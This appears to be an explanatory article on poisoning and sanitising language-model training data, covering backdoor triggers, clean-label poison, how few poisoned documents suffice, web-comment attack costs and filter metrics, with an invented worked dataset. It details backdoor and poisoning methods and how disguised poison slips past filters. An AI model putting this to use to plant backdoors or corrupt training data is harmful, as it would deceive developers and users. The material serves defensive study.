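# Removing poisoned samples from AI training data: detection, effects on content categories, and measuring what remains

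## What poisoned training data is and what removing it involves

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts examples, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Dataset sanitisation is the attempt to find these poisoned samples and remove or repair them before training.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers showed that spam padded with words from ordinary mail could make a spam filter block ordinary mail. Poisoning also happens outside research. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to pick up language from its users and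 that picked up offensive statements.

### Where outsiders can reach the data

Developers train a language model in stages, using different data for each. In pretraining, they feed the model text and adjust it until it predicts each next token (word fragment) well. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens. To get that much text, developers scrape the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also target a specific dataset. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker who buys domains on the list can replace the pages.

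Fine-tuning comes next and uses far fewer examples, most of them a request paired with a suitable answer. Developers get these from their own staff, contractors, public datasets and logged conversations. Outsiders can add examples to the public datasets and the conversations. Companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, so the attacker may be a customer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's service with datasets of 5,000 examples. Nearly all the examples were passages from books, and up to 2% were helpful answers to harmful requests. Every GPT model tested learned a moderate to significant amount of harmful behaviour, though OpenAI's moderation caught and disabled two of the tuned models.

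The last stage usually relies on preference data. People rank several answers to the same request, developers fit a second model that predicts the rankings, and then they train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An outsider can poison the data by becoming one of the rankers, and the rankings alone may not expose them. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 361,903 comparisons from more than 70 crowdworkers, who agreed with one another only 61% of the time about which answer was less harmful, so a few malicious rankings would not stand out much.

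Sources disagree about how exposed the later stages are. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as open to everybody and the later stages as out of reach for ordinary web users, but NIST points out that developers may deliberately collect instruction examples and human feedback from large numbers of people. Both descriptions are probably right, for different developers. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to know who could have written to that particular file. If ten employees wrote it, there are ten possible attackers, but if it consists of logged conversations, any user of the service could be one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) notes that an attacker can inject data into such a system just by creating an account.

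### What a harmful training example looks like

Openly harmful answers are the easiest poison to recognise, because anyone who reads the request and the answer can see what is wrong. For example, a user might ask how to cheat in a village marrow-growing contest and be given instructions. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to go along with bad requests in general.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer requests for recipes normally, but reply with the single word "cabbage" to any request containing the words "blue heron". Such a model passes any test that doesn't include the trigger. Bowen and colleagues used the year as the trigger, pairing requests dated 2024 with secure web code and requests dated 2025 with code containing a security hole. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning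 Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey triggers that range from single tokens to long templates, topics and a switch of language. They advise treating a trigger as a class of conditions, of which a fixed string is only one case. A search for odd strings will therefore miss many backdoors.

Clean-label poison has a label or answer that looks correct to a reader. For example, a training set might contain a hundred accurate kettle reviews that all dwell on the good points of one brand. No single review is false, but a model trained on them will tend to recommend that brand. The term comes from image classification, where every picture has a label, and its definitions differ slightly. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the example but cannot set its label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues,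 2025) defines clean-label poison as data that a human labeller would judge correctly labelled. The second definition is more useful for language models because it makes clear that someone checking the data should expect to find nothing wrong with any individual example.

Safety-degrading samples are harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals, and often nobody planted them. A request for three uses of vinegar, followed by a correct and friendly list, could be one. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that fine-tuning on purely benign samples can compromise the safety behaviour of models that had already learned to follow instructions. They classify this as "safety alignment drift", a change in what a model refuses that needs no trigger to appear. These samples are awkward to remove because there is no attacker to trace and no bad sentence to find, so the only evidence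 against them is their effect on the model.

These kinds overlap. A backdoor can use clean-label examples, and Li and colleagues note that one attack may both install a trigger and make the model refuse less in general. Cases are also hard to sort by intent. One scenario in Bowen and colleagues has no attacker. A company collects news articles that happen to lean to one political side, and the model becomes biased, much as it would have if somebody had arranged the imbalance.

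Sanitising training data cannot stop some attacks that are also called poisoning. Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" both for altering the training data and for tampering with the training procedure. They call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. In model poisoning, the victim downloads a model that already contains a backdoor. Cleaning the fine-tuning data does not remove that backdoor, and NIST cites work in which such backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

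### Toxic text and leaked test questions

Much of the unpleasant text in a training set is not poison. A scraped forum contains insults because people insult each other on forums, and nobody wrote them to steer a model. A developer may well want to filter such text, but a toxicity filter that finds it will miss the kettle reviews and the vinegar, because poison need not contain any offensive words. An example full of alarming words may also be exactly what the developer wants the model to learn from.

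"Contamination" is also ambiguous. In work on benchmarks, it usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data, so that a model's score reflects memory instead of ability. Bowen and colleagues use "data contamination" for poison that an attacker posts where developers are likely to scrape it. "Residual contamination", a common term in sanitisation, follows the second usage and means the poison still in the data after cleaning.

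### Harm categories, and why safety examples look like poison

Developers sort harmful content into categories, such as self-harm, fraud or hate, both to train safety classifiers and to check that a model refuses harmful requests in every category. There is no agreed list. Ji and colleagues use 14 categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2024), a classifier that marks text as safe or unsafe, also has 14, of which 13 come from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and one was added by Meta for abuse of code interpreters. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a moderation tool from the Allen Institute for AI, has 13 in four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses). According to *Opir* (2026), the first Llama Guard had six categories and Nvidia's Aegis had 13.

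BeaverTails and Llama Guard 3 each have 14 categories, but the categories differ. BeaverTails has a category for financial crime, property crime and theft, while Llama Guard 3 puts fraud under non-violent crimes, together with drug, weapons and computer crime. Animal abuse is a category in BeaverTails and a sub-point of violent crimes in Llama Guard 3. So "we kept 95% of our fraud examples" means little unless the reader knows which scheme was used, and translating between schemes loses detail. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of a later MLCommons standard into seven so that each class keeps enough training examples, and acknowledges that mapping the seven back to 12 loses information.

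Categories within one scheme also overlap. In BeaverTails, an answer can fall under several categories at once, and the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.41. People also disagree about the labels, which makes any count per category noisy. Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each item in their test set, and agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

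The categories matter for sanitisation because developers deliberately keep safety examples in the data, which pair harmful requests with a proper refusal or a safe answer. A safety example looks much like an openly harmful poison because both begin with the same kind of request. Rao and colleagues built a large part of their training set by sending each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, so the same request appears with both kinds of answer and only the answer differs.

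Refusals and harmful answers also share vocabulary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that the refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising. A refusal that calls a request illegal, dangerous and harmful contains the words that a crude filter looks for. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in the WildGuard data. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled unharmful, and deleting every example with a harmful prompt would remove them all.

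The remedy, at least for openly harmful answers, is to judge the request and answer together. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues ask whether the pair as a whole creates a risk instead of scoring each utterance for toxicity. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* likewise requires the user's request to be present whenever Llama Guard assesses an answer. Judging the pair also helps avoid flagging harmless text, such as "How to kill a Python process?", an example from Rao and colleagues that sounds violent but is a routine computing question.

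### An invented dataset

Real datasets rarely come with a complete list of their poisoned samples, which makes it hard to show what a cleaning step did. The dataset below is therefore invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It has 100,000 fine-tuning examples: 89,500 ordinary ones (recipes, code, letters), 10,000 clean safety examples and 500 poisoned examples. Each safety example and each poisoned example belongs to exactly one harm category, which is a simplification of real data.

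| Harm category (invented data) | Clean safety examples | Poisoned samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violence | 4,000 | 200 |
| Hate | 3,000 | 150 |
| Fraud | 2,000 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 600 | 30 |
| Privacy | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 |

Poison makes up 0.5% of the whole dataset but close to 5% of the examples in every harm category, so it makes sense for a filter to focus on harmful topics. Mistaken removals also do the most damage there. Losing 300 safety examples would shrink the violence category by 7.5% but the self-harm category by half. A category's coverage is whether it keeps enough varied safety examples for the model to learn from. A filter can score well overall even if coverage collapses in one of the small categories.

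### Counting what a filter did

Steinhardt and colleagues give sanitisation a compact formal statement. There is a clean dataset D<sub>c</sub> with n examples, and an attacker who has seen it adds a poisoned set D<sub>p</sub> with εn examples, where ε measures the attacker's resources. The defender chooses a feasible set F, the region of examples that look acceptable, and trains only on what falls inside it:

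(D<sub>c</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>) ∩ F

The hard part is choosing F. According to NIST, the usual assumption is that poisoned samples differ from regular ones, so outliers are suspect. Attackers use clean-label poison to try to make that assumption false.

An attacker can also distort the defender's estimate of what normal data looks like. Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that discard examples lying too far from the centre of their class. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a filter given the true centres held the error to 4% or less against every attack they tried, even with 30% poison added. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, their attack drove the error to 40%. Some data is harder to defend. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter had the true centres. Defenders should therefore have a reference set,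 a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned, to compare the rest against.

Whatever the filter, its results fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose one runs over the invented dataset and removes 1,445 examples:

| Invented result | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Poison recall, also called the sanitisation rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removed, 450 out of 500, or 90%. The clean removal rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of clean samples that it removed by mistake, 995 out of 99,500, or 1%. Precision is the share of removed samples that were poisoned, 450 out of 1,445, or about 31%. Residual contamination is the 50 poisoned samples still in the data, or 0.05% of the 98,555 samples kept. Both forms are worth giving because the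 percentage looks like success, but 50 poisoned samples may still be enough for an attack.

Precision is low here, although the filter makes few mistakes, because clean examples outnumber poisons by 199 to one. This regularly misleads people who apply a published precision figure to their own data. Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 on English responses. These figures imply a test set in which about 43% of the responses were unsafe. Llama Guard detects harmful content rather than poison, but a poison filter with the same recall and false positive rate would remove about 466 poisons and 3,980 clean examples from the invented dataset, giving a precision of about 10%. If all the clean examples it removed were safety examples, which resemble poison most, the dataset would lose nearly 40% of its safety examples.

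After a real cleaning, only the bottom row of the table is known. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the removed examples. Poison recall and residual contamination depend on how many poisoned examples the filter missed, which is unknown. A report of "99% of poison removed" is therefore either an estimate or the result of a test in which the researchers planted the poison.

The attack success rate (ASR) is not in the table because it measures the trained model. It is how often the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted in a fixed test. If 200 recipe requests containing "blue heron" bring the answer "cabbage" 30 times, the ASR is 15%. The ASR needs a baseline because clean models can show some of these behaviours too. No clean model answers "cabbage", but clean models do sometimes comply with harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the 16 models complied fully or partly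 21% of the time with no attack involved. Bowen and colleagues therefore subtract the model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. The table does not predict the ASR in any simple way, because fifty leftover poisoned samples that share one trigger may raise the ASR more than fifty scattered ones.

### The order of the work

The order of the cleaning steps matters because they depend on each other. Setting a target comes first because without one, the filter's cut-off tends to end up at whatever value is convenient. The category check comes before the training test because refilling a depleted category changes the data, and test results from the old version would be of little use for judging the new one.

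1. Set a target: how many poisons may remain, given how few an attack needs, and how many clean examples the project can afford to lose.
2. Screen every example for suspicion, by its source, its content, the way a model represents it or its effect on training.
3. Cut. Choose the level of suspicion at which an example leaves the dataset, and decide whether to delete flagged examples, repair them or have a person read them.
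4. Check what each harm category lost, and restore coverage where too few safety examples remain.
5. Estimate how much poison is left, with a margin of error.
6. Train a model on the cleaned data and test it, for the attack and for ordinary usefulness.
7. Report what the filter removed, what may remain and how anyone knows.

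## Deciding how much poison must be removed

The filter run on the invented dataset removed 90% of the 500 poisoned samples and left 50. Whether that is good enough depends on the attack. One backdoor that researchers tested failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training data, so the filter removed more than it needed to for that attack. Another took hold with 20 poisoned examples, so the filter would not have stopped it. The target should therefore be set first, as the number of poisoned samples that may remain, because a percentage removed means little until it is converted into the number left.

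### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

The largest experiments on this question are in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models' training sets had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models'. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on about 10 and about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

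Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To detect this, the researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

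Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples across the same range of dataset sizes. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which means it hardly grows in practice. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

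### The recall a target requires

Suppose an attacker has planted N poisoned samples, and the attack fails as long as no more than k of them remain. A filter with poison recall r leaves N(1 − r) poisons in the data. That number must not exceed k, so

r ≥ 1 − k/N

For the gibberish backdoor, k = 100 is a reasonable choice because it is the largest number of documents that Souly and colleagues saw fail, though the true limit lies between 100 and 250. If the attacker planted 500 documents, the filter needs a recall of 1 − 100/500, or 80%. For 10,000 documents, it needs 1 − 100/10,000, or 99%. A filter with 90% recall would leave 50 documents in the first case, which is below the limit, and 1,000 in the second, which is four times the 250 that are enough for the attack.

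| Poisons planted (N) | Required recall if k = 100 | Required recall if k = 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 500 | 80% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The person cleaning the data does not know N either, but can often estimate an upper limit from who could have written to the file. Suppose a site accepts up to 200 examples from each account, and the developer believes that nobody could run more than five accounts unnoticed. Then N is at most 1,000 and, with k = 100, the filter needs a recall of 90%. Lowering the limit to 20 examples per account would reduce the maximum N to 100, so the data would need no filtering against this attack, and changing the limit may be easier than improving the filter.

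The formula applies to each attack separately. If the 500 poisoned samples were 400 openly harmful answers and 100 clean-label samples from a different attacker, a filter could catch all of the first group and none of the second. Its overall recall would be 80%, but all 100 of the second attacker's samples would remain.

### Why the tolerable number is rarely known

The direct way to measure k is to plant a known number of poisons, train a model, test it, and repeat this with other numbers. Nobody can do this for an unseen attack. Borrowing k from a similar attack isn't safe either, because the published numbers vary too much. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), one backdoor planted in a software agent did not take hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of several strings that all had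 to appear in the input, and with ten strings most runs failed even at 10,000 examples.

Even for one backdoor in one model, k depends on the training settings. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, when they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass an ASR of 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest. A dataset that is clean enough for one team could therefore still be too poisoned for another. In their pretraining tests, packing many poisons into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes between updates, raised the number needed.

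The threshold also depends on how success is defined. Under the 80% standard, an attack that works 70% of the time counts as a failure, though many people would still find it worrying. A published threshold describes only the attack design that the researchers tested, and a more skilled attacker may need fewer examples.

For an unfamiliar attack, k should be well below the lowest relevant threshold, though the right-hand column of the table shows how much harder this makes the filtering. With 500 poisons, lowering k from 100 to 10 raises the required recall from 80% to 98%, and a filter with recall that high will usually remove many more clean examples. The developer should write down the chosen k before cleaning, because even a good statistical estimate of how much poison remains doesn't determine whether that amount is acceptable.

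### Whether adding clean data helps

If only the number of poisoned samples matters, diluting them with clean data doesn't help. A developer who doubles the clean data to dilute 500 poisoned samples still has all 500, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the backdoor will work about as well as before.

Some attacks weaken with dilution. The strength of the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) depends on the share of training samples that are poisoned, not on their number. In earlier work on preference data, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked whatever the request.

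For such attacks k grows with the dataset. If an attack fails when poison makes up no more than a share s of the data, and C clean examples remain, then

k = sC / (1 − s)

Suppose the invented dataset has 99,500 clean examples and the attack fails when poisoned examples make up 0.1% or less of the data. Then k is about 100 and the required recall is about 80%. Doubling the clean data raises k to about 199 and lowers the required recall to about 60%. If the limit were instead a fixed count of 100 poisoned examples, the required recall would stay at 80%.

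It is often hard to tell whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned samples or their number. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoning in models that write out their reasoning, reports that the success rate rose from 0% to more than 80% at a poisoning rate of 2%. In a dataset of fixed size, the share and number of poisoned samples rise together, so this result does not show which one matters.

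Even results reported as shares of the training data can suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with a small share of passages praising one brand over its rival. They then measured how often each model favoured that brand, compared with a clean model of the same size. A share of 0.01% shifted a model with 65 million parameters by 9.5 percentage points, and a share of 0.001% shifted one with 709 million parameters by 11.1 points. The larger model had about eleven times as much training text, so both saw a similar number of poisoned tokens, between 260,000 and 285,000. This looks more like an effect of number than of share, although larger models may learn more from each example.

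Clean data can also make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone. When they added clean examples of the same kind but without the trigger, the same poison produced a backdoor. In one harmless version, the model learned to answer in German when a request contained a particular name. It did so 0% of the time with the poison alone and 72% of the time with the most clean data added, and the rate stayed at 0% for other names.

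They propose that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The trigger and the task always appear together in them, so either could predict the planted behaviour, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better predictor. This explanation fits their other findings that clean data from unrelated tasks had a much weaker effect or none, and that removing the trigger from the German experiment removed the backdoor.

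Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisons, so the recall formula still applies, but k now depends on what else is in the dataset, which makes it harder to measure. A developer who trains a model only on a batch of suspect examples may conclude that thousands of them are harmless, when a few hundred would be enough to implant a backdoor in the full dataset. Safety examples might supply the same sort of contrast because they closely resemble openly harmful poison, so developers shouldn't rely on them to dilute a backdoor, though this is no reason to delete them.

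It is unclear how common the effect is. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers made themselves. Nearly all of these experiments used fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. The researchers did not test pretraining.

Clean data that comes after the poison, by contrast, can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that already had the German backdoor and trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the ASR below 30%, but choosing them required knowing which behaviour to correct, so this method would not be available to someone facing an unknown backdoor. Ordinary clean data also weakened their backdoors, but it took far more. In one fine-tuning test, the ASR fell to nearly zero only after 100,000 examples.

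### How much planted material reaches a training set

For data from the open web, N is smaller than the number of pages an attacker tampers with, because crawlers miss pages, text extraction drops parts of them, and quality filters discard most of the rest. Graf and colleagues estimated these losses with a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies the poisoned text's chances of getting through each stage. They applied it to comment sections, where anyone may be able to add text to somebody else's page.

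They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid tampering with real sites, they swapped poison for existing comments in saved copies of the pages. In 71.9% of cases the poison survived the conversion from web page to plain text. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and 5.5% got through. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product:

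0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated commenting. The 190,000 figure may be too high because it includes pages that have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need about 6,300 successful posts, though moderators and login requirements would stop many attempts.

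However, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and sat on pages full of other text. The two results together therefore do not show that 250 comments would create a backdoor. Graf and colleagues' brand experiments also suggest that later training removes much of the effect. In their largest model, with poison at 0.1% of tokens, the shift towards the favoured brand fell from 19 points to 2.6 after instruction tuning.

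The estimate covers one archive and one set of filters, and estimates for other poisoning routes can be very different. Graf and colleagues tried the same analysis on automated web adverts and found that these hardly threaten text datasets, because the plain text that crawlers extract does not include the advert's content.

At least one project, Poison Fountain, is openly trying to damage AI models by feeding faulty training data to AI companies' crawlers, Futurism reported in January 2026, citing The Register. The Register's source said the project's members work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners configure their servers to pass crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates a new page of faulty code or prose for each request.

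Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, read a sample of 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found errors such as broken logic or invented facts in 68% of them. In the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, they found 14 documents from the service, all from the developer's own feed. AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect, so the full number could be much higher. When the researchers ran code from the service through a public filtering pipeline, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Less of the service's prose passed, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the pipeline.

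Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this data, and the effect of Poison Fountain on real models is unknown. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide because Souly and colleagues' documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain produces varied errors with no common trigger. A few hundred documents containing such errors, scattered through trillions of tokens, may have no measurable effect, and nobody has established how many would.

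## Screening by source and by content

A pretraining set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, nearly all of them harmless, so developers begin with the checks that need the least computation per document. These use a document's source or wording. Most are designed to catch corrupted files, repeated text or offensive content, and they catch poison only to the extent that it resembles those things.

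### Source records and file hashes

A source record shows where a training example came from, who supplied it and any changes made since. Official advice relies heavily on such records. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance recommends that organisations require provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for every third-party dataset. The trade publication Dataversity adds that organisations need signed records of later changes to the data.

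Source records let a reviewer judge examples in groups. An accurate kettle review looks fine on its own, but a hundred that praise the same brand and come from the same account look suspicious. A reviewer who finds one poisoned sample can also use the records to pull everything else from that supplier. Source records help much less against an attacker who spreads the poison over many accounts.

Hashes protect against later tampering. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that attackers can buy a web domain that hosts part of a dataset when the domain expires. If the dataset's publisher stored a hash of every file, anyone downloading the data later could detect files the attackers replaced.

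*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned audio data, applies the idea to a whole dataset. A program computes a hash for each sample from its identifier, label and files, then hashes these together, level by level, until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing one label changes the final hash, and training stops if the final hash doesn't match the published value. Checking a single sample in a dataset of 100,000 takes only about 17 steps.

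However, a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. The guidance also warns of "frontrunning" poisoning, in which the attacker plants the material just before the developer collects it. The poisoned page then gets a valid hash, as does poison that a user submits through the ordinary form. Web pages also change for legitimate reasons, so strict checking discards updated pages along with tampered ones.

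Many developers lack the records. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a new format for them, points out that SPDX, a common format for software inventories, can store a file's checksum but has no structured way to track dataset versions. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, don't track them either.

### Duplicates

Scraped data contains many copies of the same text, and developers usually delete the extras for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Exact copies have the same hash, so finding them takes very little computation. Finding near copies takes more because the program has to compare overlapping phrases.

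Deduplication works against an attacker who posts the same text many times, if it compares passages rather than whole pages. If someone posts the same comment on 6,000 web pages, a program that removes repeated passages will delete nearly all of the copies, but one that compares whole pages may keep them all because the rest of each page is different.

Published figures for how many poisoned samples deduplication removes are hard to find. Deduplication would probably have done little against the backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues, which contained long runs of random tokens, or against Poison Fountain, which generates a new page for each request. It can also delete safety examples, because models tend to refuse in stock phrases and a program that compared only the answers might treat hundreds of refusals to different requests as duplicates.

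### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter flags documents that contain certain words or phrases. It is a text search that runs on ordinary processors without an AI model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to remove text about dual-use biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Dual-use biology is knowledge that could help with biological weapons as well as ordinary research.

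The filter flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the topic and then confirmed that each term was relevant. The list excluded terms that were too common in general biology papers.

The blocklist found 98% of the relevant documents in a test set derived from scientific papers, with a precision of 58%. When the researchers added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44%. It is probably even lower on real training data, where relevant documents are much rarer than in the test set. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which helps explain both the high recall and the many false alarms.

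Against poison, a blocklist misses anything that avoids the listed words, such as the kettle reviews, and it flags many safety examples by mistake.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take account of how a document uses a word, but it takes far more computation than a text search. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran theirs only on the documents that the blocklist had flagged. Their classifier was a small language model that they had trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

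One of the two main set-ups used the blocklist alone for pretraining and both steps for annealing, a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

| Training phase | Documents | Passed by the blocklist | Flagged by the blocklist | Removed in the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining (blocklist only) | 410 million | 91.58% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing (blocklist, then classifier) | 89 million | 90.64% | 9.36% | 4.96% |

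In the annealing data, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The whole pipeline took little computation because the classifier processed fewer than one document in ten. Even when the researchers used both the blocklist and the classifier in both training phases, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, including what was used to build the classifier.

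The filtering lowered the models' average score on questions about dual-use biology from 39.7% to 30.4%, while their average on general knowledge rose slightly, from 56.1% to 57.9%. Using the blocklist alone for both phases lowered the biology score slightly more, to 29.9%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score, to 55.5%.

The two-step filter still made some odd mistakes, such as removing a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19 and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from copying. The researchers had chosen a very low cut-off, removing any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The project's blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports that removing around 10% of the data did so little damage that the team came to see filtering too little as the more common problem. That makes sense with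 410 million documents, but a fine-tuning set with 600 self-harm examples has far fewer examples to lose, and content filters can affect small topics most.

Anthropic tried a similar approach with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several filters by their F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

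F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, scored 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The researchers used the smaller model because running the large one on the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding the large model as a second step after the small one. This did worse than the small model alone, even though the scores suggested it would help, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the scores were misleading because the test documents may look quite different from real web pages. Lacking labelled data, they had Claude write both the harmful and the harmless documents by answering exam questions. They also suggest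 that labelled examples convey what counts as harmful better than written instructions do. Either way, a difference of 0.02 on synthetic documents is a poor basis for choosing a filter.

Filtering with the small model reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by about a third. The researchers found no significant loss in the other abilities they tested.

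### From dangerous knowledge to poison

Both projects filtered out dangerous knowledge rather than planted poison. Their method of saving compute also applies to poison, since a lightweight filter can pass most of the data whatever the target is. The warning about testing filters on synthetic documents applies too, because researchers usually test poison filters on poison they made themselves.

The success rates that O'Brien and colleagues report do not carry over to screening for poison. They knew which topic they were looking for and had thousands of papers about it, while someone looking for poison may not know the topic. Missed documents also matter more when they are poisoned. A model learns little virology from a few stray papers, so a recall of 98% is enough for filtering that subject. If an attacker planted 10,000 poisoned documents, the same recall would leave 200, twice the largest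 number that failed to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Harm classifiers such as Llama Guard are better suited to filtering poison, and they catch samples that are openly harmful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, ran Llama Guard on several sets of 100 samples that weaken a model's refusals. It flagged 87 samples in the openly harmful set, 7 in the disguised set, and none in three other sets that looked entirely harmless.

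The same researchers tested the quality filters that many developers already use, which score samples on traits such as good writing. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 ordinary ones and discarded the lowest-scoring samples. Discarding 30% of the data left only 6 of the poisoned samples when they were openly harmful, but all 100 when they were disguised. Discarding 90% still left at least 91 of the disguised samples among the roughly 200 that remained, so the filter raised the share of poison from 5% to more than 45%.

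### Language models as judges

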